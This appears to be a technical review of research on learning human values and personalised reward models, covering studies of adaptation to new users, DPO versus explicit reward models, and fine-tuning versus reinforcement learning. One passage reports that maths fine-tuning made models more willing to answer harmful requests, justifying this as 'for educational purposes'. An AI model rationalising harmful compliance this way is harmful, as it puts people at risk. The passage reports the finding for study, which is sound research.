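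Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to real people's altruism. In their study, 300 American adults (190 identified as White and 110 as Latino) played a game about cooking onion soup. A second player, controlled by a program, had to walk further to fetch onions. Participants could help by leaving onions on a shared counter, but this took time away from their own soups.

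In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants 0.14. The standard deviations within the groups, 0.28 and 0.21, were much larger than the gap between these averages, so a system that learned its group's average would misjudge many individuals. The groups also differed in gender, which the researchers mention as another influence on behaviour in the game. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino participants.

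The researchers learned a separate reward from each group. Relative to a value of 1 for having onions in one's own pot, the other player having an onion was worth 0.27 in the reward learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in the one learned from White participants. In each of six new kitchen layouts, the "Latino" reward gave sharing a higher value, relative to cooking, than the "White" reward did. This comparison did not test either reward against people playing in those kitchens.

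The new scenario was a game in which an agent, at each step, either kept its savings or gave one unit of money to a poorer agent. The researchers manually matched onions in one's own pot to having money, and the other player's onion to the other agent having money. They then transferred the two numbers, added a penalty for running out of money and trained new policies. The agent with the "Latino" reward donated more often.

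The two agents differed only in whether that number was 0.27 or 0.08, so the design nearly guarantees this result. No people played the money game, so the experiment does not show whether Latino participants would themselves donate more than White participants. Oliveira and colleagues recommend testing this. They also cite a finding that Maasai men play a trust game differently when the experimenter describes it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. Altruism measured in one game may therefore not predict even the same people's behaviour in another.

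The scenario was new, but both groups had supplied training data. A policy cloned from the cooking game could not have played the money game, because it could only take cooking actions. The learned reward would also have been useless there if the researchers had not matched onions to money.

### From hand-defined values to human ones

The successes in these simulations are only weak evidence that the methods would work on people. In the two value-system studies, the simulated agents choose by a weighted sum of a few scores, and the learning method assumes that they do. High accuracy therefore shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions are true, but not that they are true of people.

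Some reasonable preferences cannot be expressed as a weighted sum. Suppose three work rotas score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on fairness and output. Someone who insists on a decent amount of both would choose the third. But if the two weights add up to one, the third rota always scores 0.4 and one of the others scores at least 0.5, so a weighted sum never picks the third. The study of groups took its agents' value systems from the policies that a weighted sum can pick out, so none of its agents had a preference like this. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave non-linear and context-dependent value systems to future work.

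The failures are more informative. If a method can't distinguish a wish to save fuel from a wish to arrive early when given the entire policy of a perfectly consistent driver, it is unlikely to do so from a few trips by a real driver. If an accurate reward can produce incompetent behaviour with two values, there is little reason to expect that adding more values will fix this.

These studies also do not show whether estimating values has any advantage over imitation when values change. The two value-system studies and the cooking-game study did not compare value estimation with an imitator given the same information about an agent.

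## Can a reward model adapt to a person it never trained on?

In the driving simulations, the learning method had access to each driver's complete policy, but a new chatbot user might make only a dozen choices between pairs of responses. Experiments by Barreto and colleagues suggest that a reward model can learn a lot about a new user from so few choices if the user judges responses by criteria that the training raters also used. Tests with real people have found much smaller gains.

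### More data or more raters?

A developer can measure a model's average loss on the training data, but new users depend on its average loss across the whole population. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the two. Suppose *m* raters each judge *n* pairs of responses, and the loss always lies between 0 and 1. For any given model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most

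ε = (1/3*m*) · [*g* + √(*g*² + 18*gm*(*W*/*n* + *B*))], where *g* = ln(2/δ).

*W* is how much the loss varies across one person's choices, averaged over people. *B* is how much the average loss varies from person to person. As *n* grows, *W*/*n* shrinks towards zero but *B* stays the same. Ten thousand choices from one rater therefore give a precise estimate of how well the model predicts that rater, but not of how well it predicts other people.

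For example, if *W* is 0.04, *B* is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, twenty raters who make 100 choices each give a bound of 0.149. If they each made infinitely many choices, the bound would fall only to 0.148. But if 2,000 raters made one choice each, the same amount of data as in the first case, the bound would be 0.014.

In practice, a model that learns each rater's personal weights needs several choices from each rater, because one choice reveals very little about that rater's weights. The theorem also assumes that the raters and the future users come from the same population. If every rater is a software engineer, recruiting more of them tightens the bound only for software engineers.

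### Shared criteria and personal weights

Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model scores responses by the weighted sum introduced earlier, with features φ that all users share and weights **w** for each user. During training, the network learns φ and every rater's weights together by predicting which response each rater chose. The developer only has to record which choices came from the same person. Nobody has to name the criteria, which is useful because people often can't say why they prefer one answer to another.

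With the features frozen, the model predicts that a new user will choose *y*⁺ over *y*⁻ with probability

σ(⟨φ(*x*, *y*⁺) − φ(*x*, *y*⁻), **w**⟩),

and the only unknown is **w**. Finding the weights that best fit the user's choices is then logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best.

The developer also has to choose the number of features. The model needs enough to represent everything the raters disagree about, but with too many it can become a collection of separate models, one per rater, that don't help predict a new person's preferences.

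### Ten choices from a stranger

In the main experiment, Barreto and colleagues used about 61,000 pairs of chatbot responses and 60 constructed raters, each of whom liked or disliked each of the 13 measurable properties described earlier. The model, based on a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, had no access to the list of properties and learned 32 features of its own. It then adapted to 500 held-out users. A baseline model that treated all raters as one person predicted 62.6% of these users' choices.

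| Choices from each new user | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five choices or fewer, the adapted model did worse than the baseline, which does not adapt. Many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes fit five choices, and the model has to settle on one. A sensible system would treat a newcomer as an average user until it had about ten choices. After that, most of the improvement came within the first 30 choices. A more accurate reward model does not always produce better behaviour, but the held-out users did prefer the adapted model's picks from a pool of candidate responses to the baseline's picks.

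The researchers tested whether telling raters apart during training matters by taking the baseline's features and refitting only the final layer to each new user. With ten choices per user, this scored 62.9%, about the same as no adaptation. They conclude that features learned from pooled choices miss what people disagree about. This is plausible, but overfitting may explain part of the failure, because the refitted baseline had 1,024 weights to estimate from ten choices, while the reward-feature model had 32.

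Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o stayed at chance with the same ten choices. The researchers suspect that both models ignored the examples and applied their own standards, which have little to do with adverbs or vowels. They tested this with a user who cared only about helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4. Gemini predicted 63.4% of this user's choices with no examples and 62.0% with ten, so the examples made no real difference. GPT-4o predicted 63.9% with ten. Both models therefore did fairly well when the user's standard resembled their own.

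The prompt may partly explain the poor result. In it, the model was told to act as "an impartial judge" and be "as objective as possible". The ten choices were presented as help with understanding the task, with no mention that they came from the person whose next choice the model had to predict. The reward-feature model also had the advantage of having trained on tens of thousands of choices that depended on the same 13 properties.

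Newer models do better than chance on personal preferences but are far from perfect. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in all three subject areas. Larger models did not always score higher. One reward model with 7 billion parameters beat a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family in every area.

### How new were the new users?

The held-out users did not differ much from the training raters, because they combined the same likes and dislikes in new ways. In the standard setting, each user liked each property with probability 0.7, so two users agreed on 58% of the properties on average (0.7² + 0.3²).

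A new user would typically agree with the most similar of the 60 training raters on 11 of the 13. About one new user in twenty would match at least one rater on all 13.

Barreto and colleagues also drew the training raters and the new users from populations that differed in how likely people were to like each property. Both models became less accurate, and the baseline's accuracy fell much more. To test a new value, the researchers could have made every training rater indifferent to one property and then given the new users strong views about it.

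The leave-one-out test, in which existing reward models stand in for users, comes closer to real preferences. After 50 examples from the held-out reward model, the reward-feature model matched or significantly beat both the baseline and the refitted baseline in most cases. The researchers expect a larger advantage with real individuals, because each of these reward models averages the opinions of many people. However, in one version of the test, three developers each supplied two of the eight reward models. When one of a pair was held out, the other usually stayed in training, so some held-out users may have had a near-duplicate in the training set.

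### Other ways to represent a stranger

Variational preference learning (VPL) replaces the fitting of weights with a second network, called an encoder. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, have the encoder turn a few of a user's choices into a probability distribution over a hidden variable *z*, a list of numbers that summarises the user. The reward model then takes *z* as an extra input. Training maximises

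average log P(choice | *z*) − KL(*q*(*z* | choices) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

The first term favours summaries that explain the user's choices, and the second keeps the encoder's distribution *q* close to a fixed starting distribution *p*. A wide *q* indicates more uncertainty about the user, so the system can use it to select the questions whose answers would reduce that uncertainty most.

VPL could in principle adapt to people it never trained on, but its test on chatbot responses included new comparisons and no new people. As Barreto and colleagues point out, the same four simulated raters appeared in training and testing, and each judged responses on only one of helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. On a close copy of this test, the reward-feature model scored 61.6% and VPL 61.5%.

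*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents each person as a mixture of a few prototypes. In one version, each user has an ideal point, and responses closer to that point score higher. The ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes' points, with non-negative weights. For a new user, the system learns only these weights.

Modelling each person as a mixture of prototypes saves data, but it can't represent everyone's preferences. If one prototype scores 50-word summaries highest and the other scores 200-word summaries highest, a mixture can represent someone who wants 125 words but not someone who wants 400. Barreto and colleagues note this limit and add that *LoRe* restricts its weights in the same way.

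After seeing ten choices from each new person, PAL predicted 91.6% of their preferences between Reddit summaries, against 92.8% for people in the training data. A personalised form of DPO scored 91% for training users and 55% for new ones. But in this version of the dataset, the majority always prefer longer summaries and the minority always prefer shorter ones, so each new person had one of two preferences that were both common in training. The personalised DPO method gives new users a generic profile, so it probably could not tell which preference each one had.

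Group preference optimisation (GPO) learns to infer a group's preferences from examples, without fitting at test time. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, train a small transformer on answers to opinion surveys. Each training step picks a group, reveals a random number of its answers and scores the transformer's predictions for the rest. The trained transformer can then use some of a new group's answers to predict the others. The researchers tested this on whole demographic groups and countries held out of training.

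Meta reward modelling, the method in *One Adapts to Any*, keeps the weighted sum but also learns where a new user's weights should start. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Pick a few training users and give them all the same starting weights.
2. Adjust each user's weights with one small step, using 10% of their choices.
3. Test the adjusted weights on the other 90%.
4. Change the starting weights and the shared features so that step 2 will work better next time, paying most attention to the users with the worst results.

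Starting a newcomer with weights chosen to suit people in general addresses the reward-feature model's weakness with five choices or fewer. The researchers held out half of the people in two datasets of real preferences.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) uses written descriptions instead of lists of numbers. Its language model reads a user's past choices, writes a profile of the user and a weighted list of criteria for the current question, and scores each response against the list. The criteria can change with the context. One user's list for music recommendations put most weight on specific, usable suggestions, while the list for a question about moral responsibility added openness to several viewpoints. Because the criteria are in words, the model can include one that no training user mentioned, which a weighted sum of frozen features can't do. The system can also write several lists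 and average their scores with scores based on similar users.

### Constructed users and real people

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, including VPL, GPO, a separate model for each user and a language model that looks up a user's most relevant past choices. They tested adaptation to new users on only one of their three datasets, Personal-LLM, which uses reward models in place of people.

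| Method | 30 choices | 100 choices | 300 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model, no adaptation | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Model of the most similar training user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Pooled model, retrained on the new user | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |
| Separate model with the new user's full data | 85% | 85% | 85% |

With 30 choices, GPO closed about four-fifths of the gap between the pooled model and a model trained on the new user's full data. Retraining the pooled model on the new user made it slightly worse.

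GPO did less well on P-SOUPS, where simulated users take opposite sides on matters such as style. It scored about 50% even for users in its training data, while the best method reached 86%. That method, which learns a profile for each user alongside a general one, had the highest average on all three datasets. But for the Personal-LLM user who usually disagreed with the majority, it scored 57%, against 71% for a separate model. The method also has no built-in way to handle a new user.

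Personal-LLM is still a common benchmark. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) tests its method on that dataset and two others with constructed users. The way such users and their test pairs are constructed can leave little room for adaptation to improve accuracy. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), each new user is a weighted combination of ten reward models, and each test pair has one response from the top of that user's ranking and one from the bottom. A single reward model for all users scored 92.4% on these easy pairs. Two models that combine several specialised reward models became less accurate after adapting to 50 examples.

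With real people, the gains from personalisation have been small. These are results from *One Adapts to Any* for people who were not in the training data, averaged over 20 random splits:

| Method | PRISM conversations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| *LoRe* | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Meta reward modelling | 64.9% | 69.0% |

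The last row shows the version built on the same pretrained reward model as most of the other methods. A version built on a newer reward model reached 65.2% and 69.6%. On PRISM, none of the four earlier methods beat a single model for everyone. All six methods did about as well for new people as for training users, but this is weak evidence of transfer, because most of them had learned little about the training users as individuals.

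The gains may be small because the method had only about three conversations from each new PRISM participant to adapt from. Participants may also mostly agree, or they may choose inconsistently, and neither dataset makes it easy to tell which. Using more than two shared features brought no noticeable improvement, which suggests the method found few stable differences between people in these data. The worst-served tenth of new PRISM users scored 38%, which is below chance, but with so few test conversations each, some people would score badly by luck.

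Zhang and colleagues report larger gains on versions of PRISM and Chatbot Arena filtered to keep preferences that are hard to predict and differ between people. On PRISM, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.3%, and 68.1% when it averaged many lists of criteria. An ordinary reward model scored 63.3%, while GPO, VPL and PAL scored between 56% and 59%. Accuracy fell to 57.7% when the system used only the preferences of similar users instead of the person's own history.

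Their separate test on new users provides only limited evidence that P-GenRM adapts to individuals. Six language models answered questions from users of the StackExchange websites, and three other language models scored the answers against each user's stated needs. P-GenRM received three past interactions per user, and the researchers checked whether its scores ranked the six models in the same order as the judges' scores. The average rank correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.62 for a general model with 235 billion parameters. With six models ranked in each of three subject areas, that difference is equivalent to swapping two adjacent models in one of the three rankings. A system could also rank the models correctly without knowing anything about individuals, because a model that writes better answers will probably please most people.

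### What adaptation can damage

Retraining a reward model on someone's preferences can change how it scores things unrelated to those preferences. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already favoured safe and well-reasoned responses and retrained it on each of their datasets. They report losses of up to 20% on safety and reasoning, which they call a "personalization tax".

| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning |
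|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 92% | 84% |
| P-SOUPS, separate model for each user | 82% | 77% |
| P-SOUPS, one pooled model | 70% | 58% |
| Personal-LLM, separate models | 88% | 83% |
| Personal-LLM, one pooled model | 83% | 75% |
| Reddit summaries, separate models | 93% | 84% |
| Reddit summaries, one pooled model | 87% | 83% |

The pooled model, which does not personalise, lost more than the separate models on every dataset. The damage therefore seems to come more from retraining on these data than from personalisation. The damage was worst on P-SOUPS, where users' opposite preferences give a pooled model contradictory examples. But the separate models for P-SOUPS also lost ten points on safety while learning preferences about expertise, informativeness and style.

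The reward-feature model freezes its features, so a new user can't erase what the network has learned. But the weight fitted to that user for safety can still be small or even negative. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding features for agreed standards such as safety, and using the reward model only to choose among responses from a language model that is already safe. A developer could also fix the weight on safety for everyone, but would then have to decide which values users can't reweight.

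## Which approach does better when the two are compared directly?

No approach does best in every direct comparison. Explicit reward models usually rank responses more accurately than models trained with DPO, especially when the wording is unfamiliar, but more accurate ranking doesn't reliably lead to better responses. In one test with new users, showing a language model a few of the user's past choices worked better than guiding it with a reward model. None of the main comparisons left a value out of training and then tested the methods on it.

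### Why implicit reward models lean on particular words

Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and loss. They then compared how often each type ranked the preferred response higher.

Their explanation of the results looks at what one small training step does to the score of a response that is not in the training data. For simplicity, it assumes that the network's internal representations stay fixed and only the final layer learns. Let **h** be the representation of the new response with its prompt, and **h**⁺ and **h**⁻ those of the chosen and rejected responses in the training example. The explicit model's score for the new response changes by

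Δ*r* = η*g* ⟨**h**, **h**⁺ − **h**⁻⟩,

where η is the size of the step and *g* is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The score rises if the network represents the new response as more like the chosen response than the rejected one. Language models tend to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, so training on "The claim is false" should also raise the score of "The claim is untrue".

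In the implicit model, every word of the new response interacts with every word of the training responses. For a word *v* in the new response and a word *w* in the chosen one, the coefficient of this interaction is

ρ = 𝟙[*v* = *w*] − P(*v* in *w*'s place) − P(*w* in *v*'s place) + *A*,

where 𝟙[*v* = *w*] is 1 if the words are the same and 0 otherwise. *A* measures how far the model's predictions for the two places agree: it multiplies each word's probabilities in the two places and adds up the results.

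Suppose that after "The claim is", the model gives "false" a probability of 50%, "untrue" 40% and some third word 10%. Then *A* is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. If the chosen response says "false", the coefficient for "false" is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42, and the coefficient for "untrue" is −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. This part of the training step therefore lowers the score of "untrue", even though it means the same as "false", because a language model can make one word more likely at a given place in a sentence only by making others less likely there.

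Razin and colleagues also prove that, when responses are a single word, an implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on pairs of words absent from training, however long it trains. This is because training changes only the parameters for words in the training pairs. An explicit model can rank the new words correctly if its representations separate good answers from bad ones.

A simple experiment produced an even larger gap. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement in one of four wordings, and the rejected responses expressed disagreement in one of four others. Both kinds of model ranked these wordings perfectly, even for new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored 2%. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the implicit models systematically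 preferred disagreement when the wording was new.

The gaps were mostly smaller on more realistic data:

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same test responses, paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
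| Maths | Maths from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models scored ten points higher than the other kind when trained on chat and tested on maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. After training on maths, the two kinds scored about the same on chat and code, but only because both were close to chance.

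Other researchers had suggested that implicit models rank badly because they must also learn to write good responses, which can be harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this on a puzzle that asks for a route through every point of a network and back to the start, and found that implicit models can learn to rank responses without learning to produce correct ones. The implicit models never produced a correct route, but they ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit models' 98.0%.

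The researchers changed the wording and the subject in these tests, but not anyone's values. The results suggest that an explicit reward model would better serve a new community that expressed a familiar value in unfamiliar words, but they give little reason to expect the same advantage if the value itself were unfamiliar.

### When the prompt says what the user prefers

The RMGAP benchmark does vary the preferences. Zhou and Li had language models write four responses to each request, differing in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, and then write a prompt to suit each response. The prompts for defining armed robbery include one for a precise definition for legal documents and another for a chatty explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

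In this design, each response is the best answer to one prompt and a worse answer to the other three. A reward model that ignored the prompts and always ranked the four responses in the same order would therefore score exactly 50% on pairs and 25% on best-of-four, which gives a useful baseline.

Two of the 24 models share an 8-billion-parameter Llama backbone and come from the same project, Tulu 3. The explicit reward model scored 62.7% on pairs and 39.3% on best-of-four. The model trained with DPO scored 55.4% and 31.1%, only slightly better than a model whose choices did not depend on what the user had asked for. The explicit model led by five to nine points on pairs in each of the benchmark's four areas (chat, writing, reasoning and safety).

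Some of this gap may have other causes. The two models share a backbone but may not have trained on the same preferences. The DPO model's score also adds up over all the words in a response, so length could affect it. The most verbose responses were about twice as long as the tersest.

The explicit reward models scored from 50.0% to 70.0%, a much wider spread than the gap between the two Tulu models, so using an explicit reward model did not guarantee a good result. A general language model with 7 billion parameters, asked only whether each response was good, scored 66.8%. It beat the explicit Tulu model without any training as a reward model.

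These preferences concern style, and a model can read them in the prompt rather than infer them from the user's past behaviour. The benchmark is therefore more like a test that describes the new values than one that gives examples of them, though the values it describes are familiar.

### Better ranking without better responses

*Ultra-DPO* (2026) compares DPO with reinforcement learning from a learned reward model, using a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. As DPO moved the policy further from its starting point, the model became steadily better at ranking held-out pairs of responses. But its own responses, which are what users see, did not improve steadily. The share that beat the starting model's rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the reward and the share of winning responses rose together over the whole range tested. DPO did better while both policies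 were still close to the starting point, so the better choice depends on how far a developer means to change the model. The experiment did not test whether either method generalises to unseen values, because it held out only pairs of responses.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, ran a similar test on people who were not in the training data. They collected the abstracts and titles of research papers from 485 authors for training and another 126 for testing, with about 49 examples each. The system wrote a title for an abstract, and the researchers compared it with the author's actual title. In training, each author's own title counted as the preferred response and the title of a similar paper as the rejected one.

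The study's reward models guide a language model as it writes, a method called reward-guided decoding. At each step, the system takes the likeliest next words and picks the word *v* with the highest value of

log π(*v* | text so far) + λ*r*(*v* | text so far),

where *r* is the score from the reward model and λ sets how much it counts. Suppose the language model gives "A" a 50% chance of starting the title and "Towards" a 20% chance. The difference in their logarithms is 0.92, so with λ set to one, the system starts with "Towards" only if the reward model scores it at least 0.92 higher. This is much cheaper than training a separate policy for every user.

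The alternative was to put eight of the author's past examples into the prompt, each with its preferred and rejected title, and let the language model write. In one version, the examples were random. In the other, the system retrieved the ones most relevant to the new abstract. The scores below measure how many words the new title shares with the author's real one, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match:

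| Size of language model (parameters) | No personalisation | Best result with a reward model | Random examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 47.4 | 48.9 |

In the two smaller models, reward guidance worked better than examples. From 3 billion parameters upwards, both kinds of examples beat every reward model, and at 7 billion the retrieved examples led by about three points, presumably because larger models are better at working out what examples have in common. The study lists the same score, 40.7, for personalised DPO at every size, so it doesn't show how DPO compares as models grow.

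A reward model's accuracy at ranking titles barely predicted the quality of the titles it helped to write. With the largest language model, one reward model trained for everybody ranked 85.0% of new authors' pairs correctly and *LoRe*, a personalised method, ranked 65.6%, but both led to a score of 46.0. A variant of *LoRe* matched the general model's 85.0% but scored only 41.1, below the result with no personalisation. Little of the small gain from reward guidance came from tailoring to individual authors, since the general reward model did about as well as the best personalised one.

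Rezk and colleagues also show how an evaluation can hide this. The general reward model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time. Another reward model did the same with its own titles 99.8% of the time, although those titles were slightly worse than the unguided ones on the measure of shared words.

Personalised estimation did better on a simpler problem. In a dataset of Reddit summaries where each person has one of two style preferences, language models guided by *LoRe* ranked about 81% of new people's pairs correctly, compared with 62% to 65% without that guidance. On the more varied PRISM conversations, none of the personalised reward models predicted new people's preferences as accurately as a single model for everyone. Other researchers have found similar results.

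### What the title test says about imitation

The result supports the idea that a policy can adapt to a new person without computing a score for each outcome. It only partly supports imitation, because the prompts included rejected titles as well as the author's own, and a pure imitator would see only what the author wrote. The study doesn't report how much the rejected titles helped.

The comparison also put the estimators at a disadvantage. The reward model had half a billion parameters, even when it guided a language model 14 times as large. It also had to score unfinished titles, and a scoring method that works for whole responses may be misleading when applied to only the first few words. Rezk and colleagues chose this method because training a policy for each user, or generating many candidates and picking the best, would take too much computation or time. Those methods might get better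 results from the same reward model.

Values play little part in this task. The rejected title came from a different paper, so a reward model could often rank the pair correctly by checking which title fitted the abstract. That would explain why a model with no information about the author reached 85%. A language model can also improve its titles by copying an author's favourite phrasing or technical terms, which isn't evidence that it has understood what the author cares about.

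In Barreto and colleagues' test, older language models performed at chance when given ten examples in the prompt, but the simulated users cared about properties such as the number of adverbs. An author's titles, by contrast, resemble one another in ways that language models already copy well. Examples in a prompt may therefore work best when a new person's preferences resemble patterns the model learned in pretraining, and worst when the person's values are unfamiliar to it.

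### Does reinforcement learning generalise better than fine-tuning?

Many more studies compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, but they bear on values only indirectly, because the reward comes from a program that checks answers rather than from an estimate of what anyone wants. Such a reward does not have to be learned, and it is never wrong about the task.

The best known is by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In one of their tasks, an 11-billion-parameter model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. At test time, the prompt said that they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". The two training methods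 used equal amounts of computation, with these results under the new rules:

| Task | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Streets described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Streets shown as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card figures are puzzles solved, and the street figures are individual steps taken correctly.

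Under the new card rule, a king counts for something different, much as fairness can mean different things to two groups that both prize it. Fine-tuned models kept applying the old rule even though the prompt stated the new one.

However, this comparison doesn't isolate the difference between imitation and reward. Reinforcement learning started from a fine-tuned model, and on the card task every attempt without that first stage failed. The model trained by reinforcement learning could also revise its answers after feedback from the checker. With the same total computation, one round of checking raised the score under the new card rule by only 0.5 points, while ten rounds raised it by 6.0. Part of reinforcement learning's advantage therefore came from information that the imitation-trained model never received.

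Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that the training data caused the failure. If the rule never changes during training, a model can ignore the part of the prompt that states it. They tested this by stating a new rule in the prompt but marking answers by the old one. A Llama model trained on one card rule solved 68% of these puzzles, close to the 71% it solved under its training rule, so it could still do the arithmetic but no longer used the rule stated in the prompt.

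They then tried two remedies: varying the rule from one training example to the next, and adding worked reasoning to the answers. These are the results for the same Llama model:

| Training | Face cards all count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, one rule | 0% | 0% |
| Answers only, varied rules | 64% | 6% |
| Worked reasoning, one rule | 91% | 86% |
| Worked reasoning, varied rules | 93% | 89% |
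| Reinforcement learning | 87% | 76% |

Training on varied rules enabled the model to follow a new rule when the numbers were familiar, but it needed worked reasoning to handle 11, 12 and 13, which were larger than any card in its training. With varied rules and worked reasoning together, imitation beat reinforcement learning on both tests, although reinforcement learning still did better for this model with five cards instead of four.

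The models imitated reasoning from another model that had been trained on the task with reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues also used the test results to choose which saved version of each model to report, picking the one with the best average score. They did this for every method, and the largest differences between methods are too big to be explained by it, but it makes the smaller ones less reliable.

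Lin and colleagues found that a model learned to follow rules when its training rules varied. This is useful for value alignment because a policy that takes a user's past choices as input can similarly learn to ignore those choices unless its training users disagree. Lin and colleagues did not test this with people's preferences, and they stated every rule in their experiment outright.

Later replies have found further reasons why fine-tuning appears weak. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on worked solutions to maths problems and tested them on other subjects. Scores on the other subjects often fell at first and rose above the starting level only with longer training, so a short experiment could make fine-tuning look worse than it is. One model scored 44.1% on a graduate-level science test before training. With the same number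 of training steps, it scored 46.8% after one pass through 20,000 examples and 59.9% after eight passes through 2,500. Weaker models gained little and tended to copy the length of the solutions more than the reasoning in them.

Training on maths also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests. Their reasoning often included a justification for answering, for instance that the request was "for educational purposes". The effect was much smaller when the training solutions left out the reasoning. So a model trained by imitation can get better at new subjects while getting worse at upholding a value that its training examples never mentioned.

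Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning usually gets more data than fine-tuning. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each maths problem, while standard fine-tuning used one correct solution. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on twelve tests outside maths from 33.8 to 43.8, and standard fine-tuning did worse. When the researchers gave fine-tuning as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000 including incorrect ones, it generalised about as well. The best mixture of data did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of that mixture came from the model trained with reinforcement learning, so fine-tuning still depended on behaviour that a reward had already shaped.

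The training objective may matter as well. In fine-tuning, the push towards a demonstrated word is proportional to 1/*p*, where *p* is the model's current probability for that word. A word with a probability of 1% therefore gets a push 90 times as strong as one with a probability of 90%. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, remove this imbalance by multiplying each word's loss by *p*, which takes one changed line of code. They report better generalisation on maths, code and tasks that combine text with images. The change may not help with unfamiliar values, because the improbable words in a demonstration may be the ones that show how a person differs from everyone else.

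### The comparison that is still missing

Two searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compares a value estimator with an imitator on wholly held-out values while keeping everything else the same. The searches did not cover older work or specifically target comparisons of inverse reinforcement learning with behavioural cloning, so they may have missed one.

Several studies come close to directly comparing how well methods generalise to unseen values. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) compares fine-tuning with DPO under matched training on four values from Schwartz's theory: stimulation, power, security and hedonism. On the paper's scale, fine-tuning strengthened stimulation more than DPO did (0.25 against 0.08), while DPO strengthened power (0.09) and fine-tuning left it almost unchanged (−0.01). Both methods weakened security, and they had similar results on hedonism. Neither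 method was better across all four values. The study measured each model on the value it had been trained on, so the results show how well the methods teach a value, not whether they generalise to a new one.

*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) compares fine-tuning with DPO and a method that directly adjusts a model's internal activity. All three start from the same survey statements about values, but only DPO and the third method also receive descriptions of the opposite values. The target value is again part of the training.

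Liu and colleagues test both DPO and fine-tuning on values other than the one they trained on. But they use different data and starting models for the two methods, and neither method uses an explicit reward model.

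## Do models learn the value or the surface features that accompany it?

Suppose a user compares AI assistants and always picks the one less likely to harm anyone, which is also the more formal one. These choices fit a user who cares about harm, formality or both. The difference matters when the user has to choose between a careful assistant that writes casually and a reckless one that writes formally. It also matters for new users, because a reward model that has learned to score formality may have no feature for harm that their choices could reweight.

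### A test that separates the two

In the *Deep Value Benchmark*, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues deliberately made values coincide with surface preferences, then removed the coincidence. The 11 values were six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice and not harming others, and five from Schwartz's theory, such as tradition and security. The team combined these with 20 surface preferences, each with two opposite options, such as frequent or minimal feedback. Crowdworkers' ratings helped them choose preferences that most people consider shallow, that apply in many settings and that have no obviously better option.

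Each test has three steps:

1. The researchers choose two values, *v*₁ and *v*₂, and the two sides of a surface preference, *s*₁ and *s*₂.
2. The model reads 5, 20 or 40 examples in its prompt. In each one, a user picks an option that combines *v*₁ with *s*₁ over one that combines *v*₂ with *s*₂.
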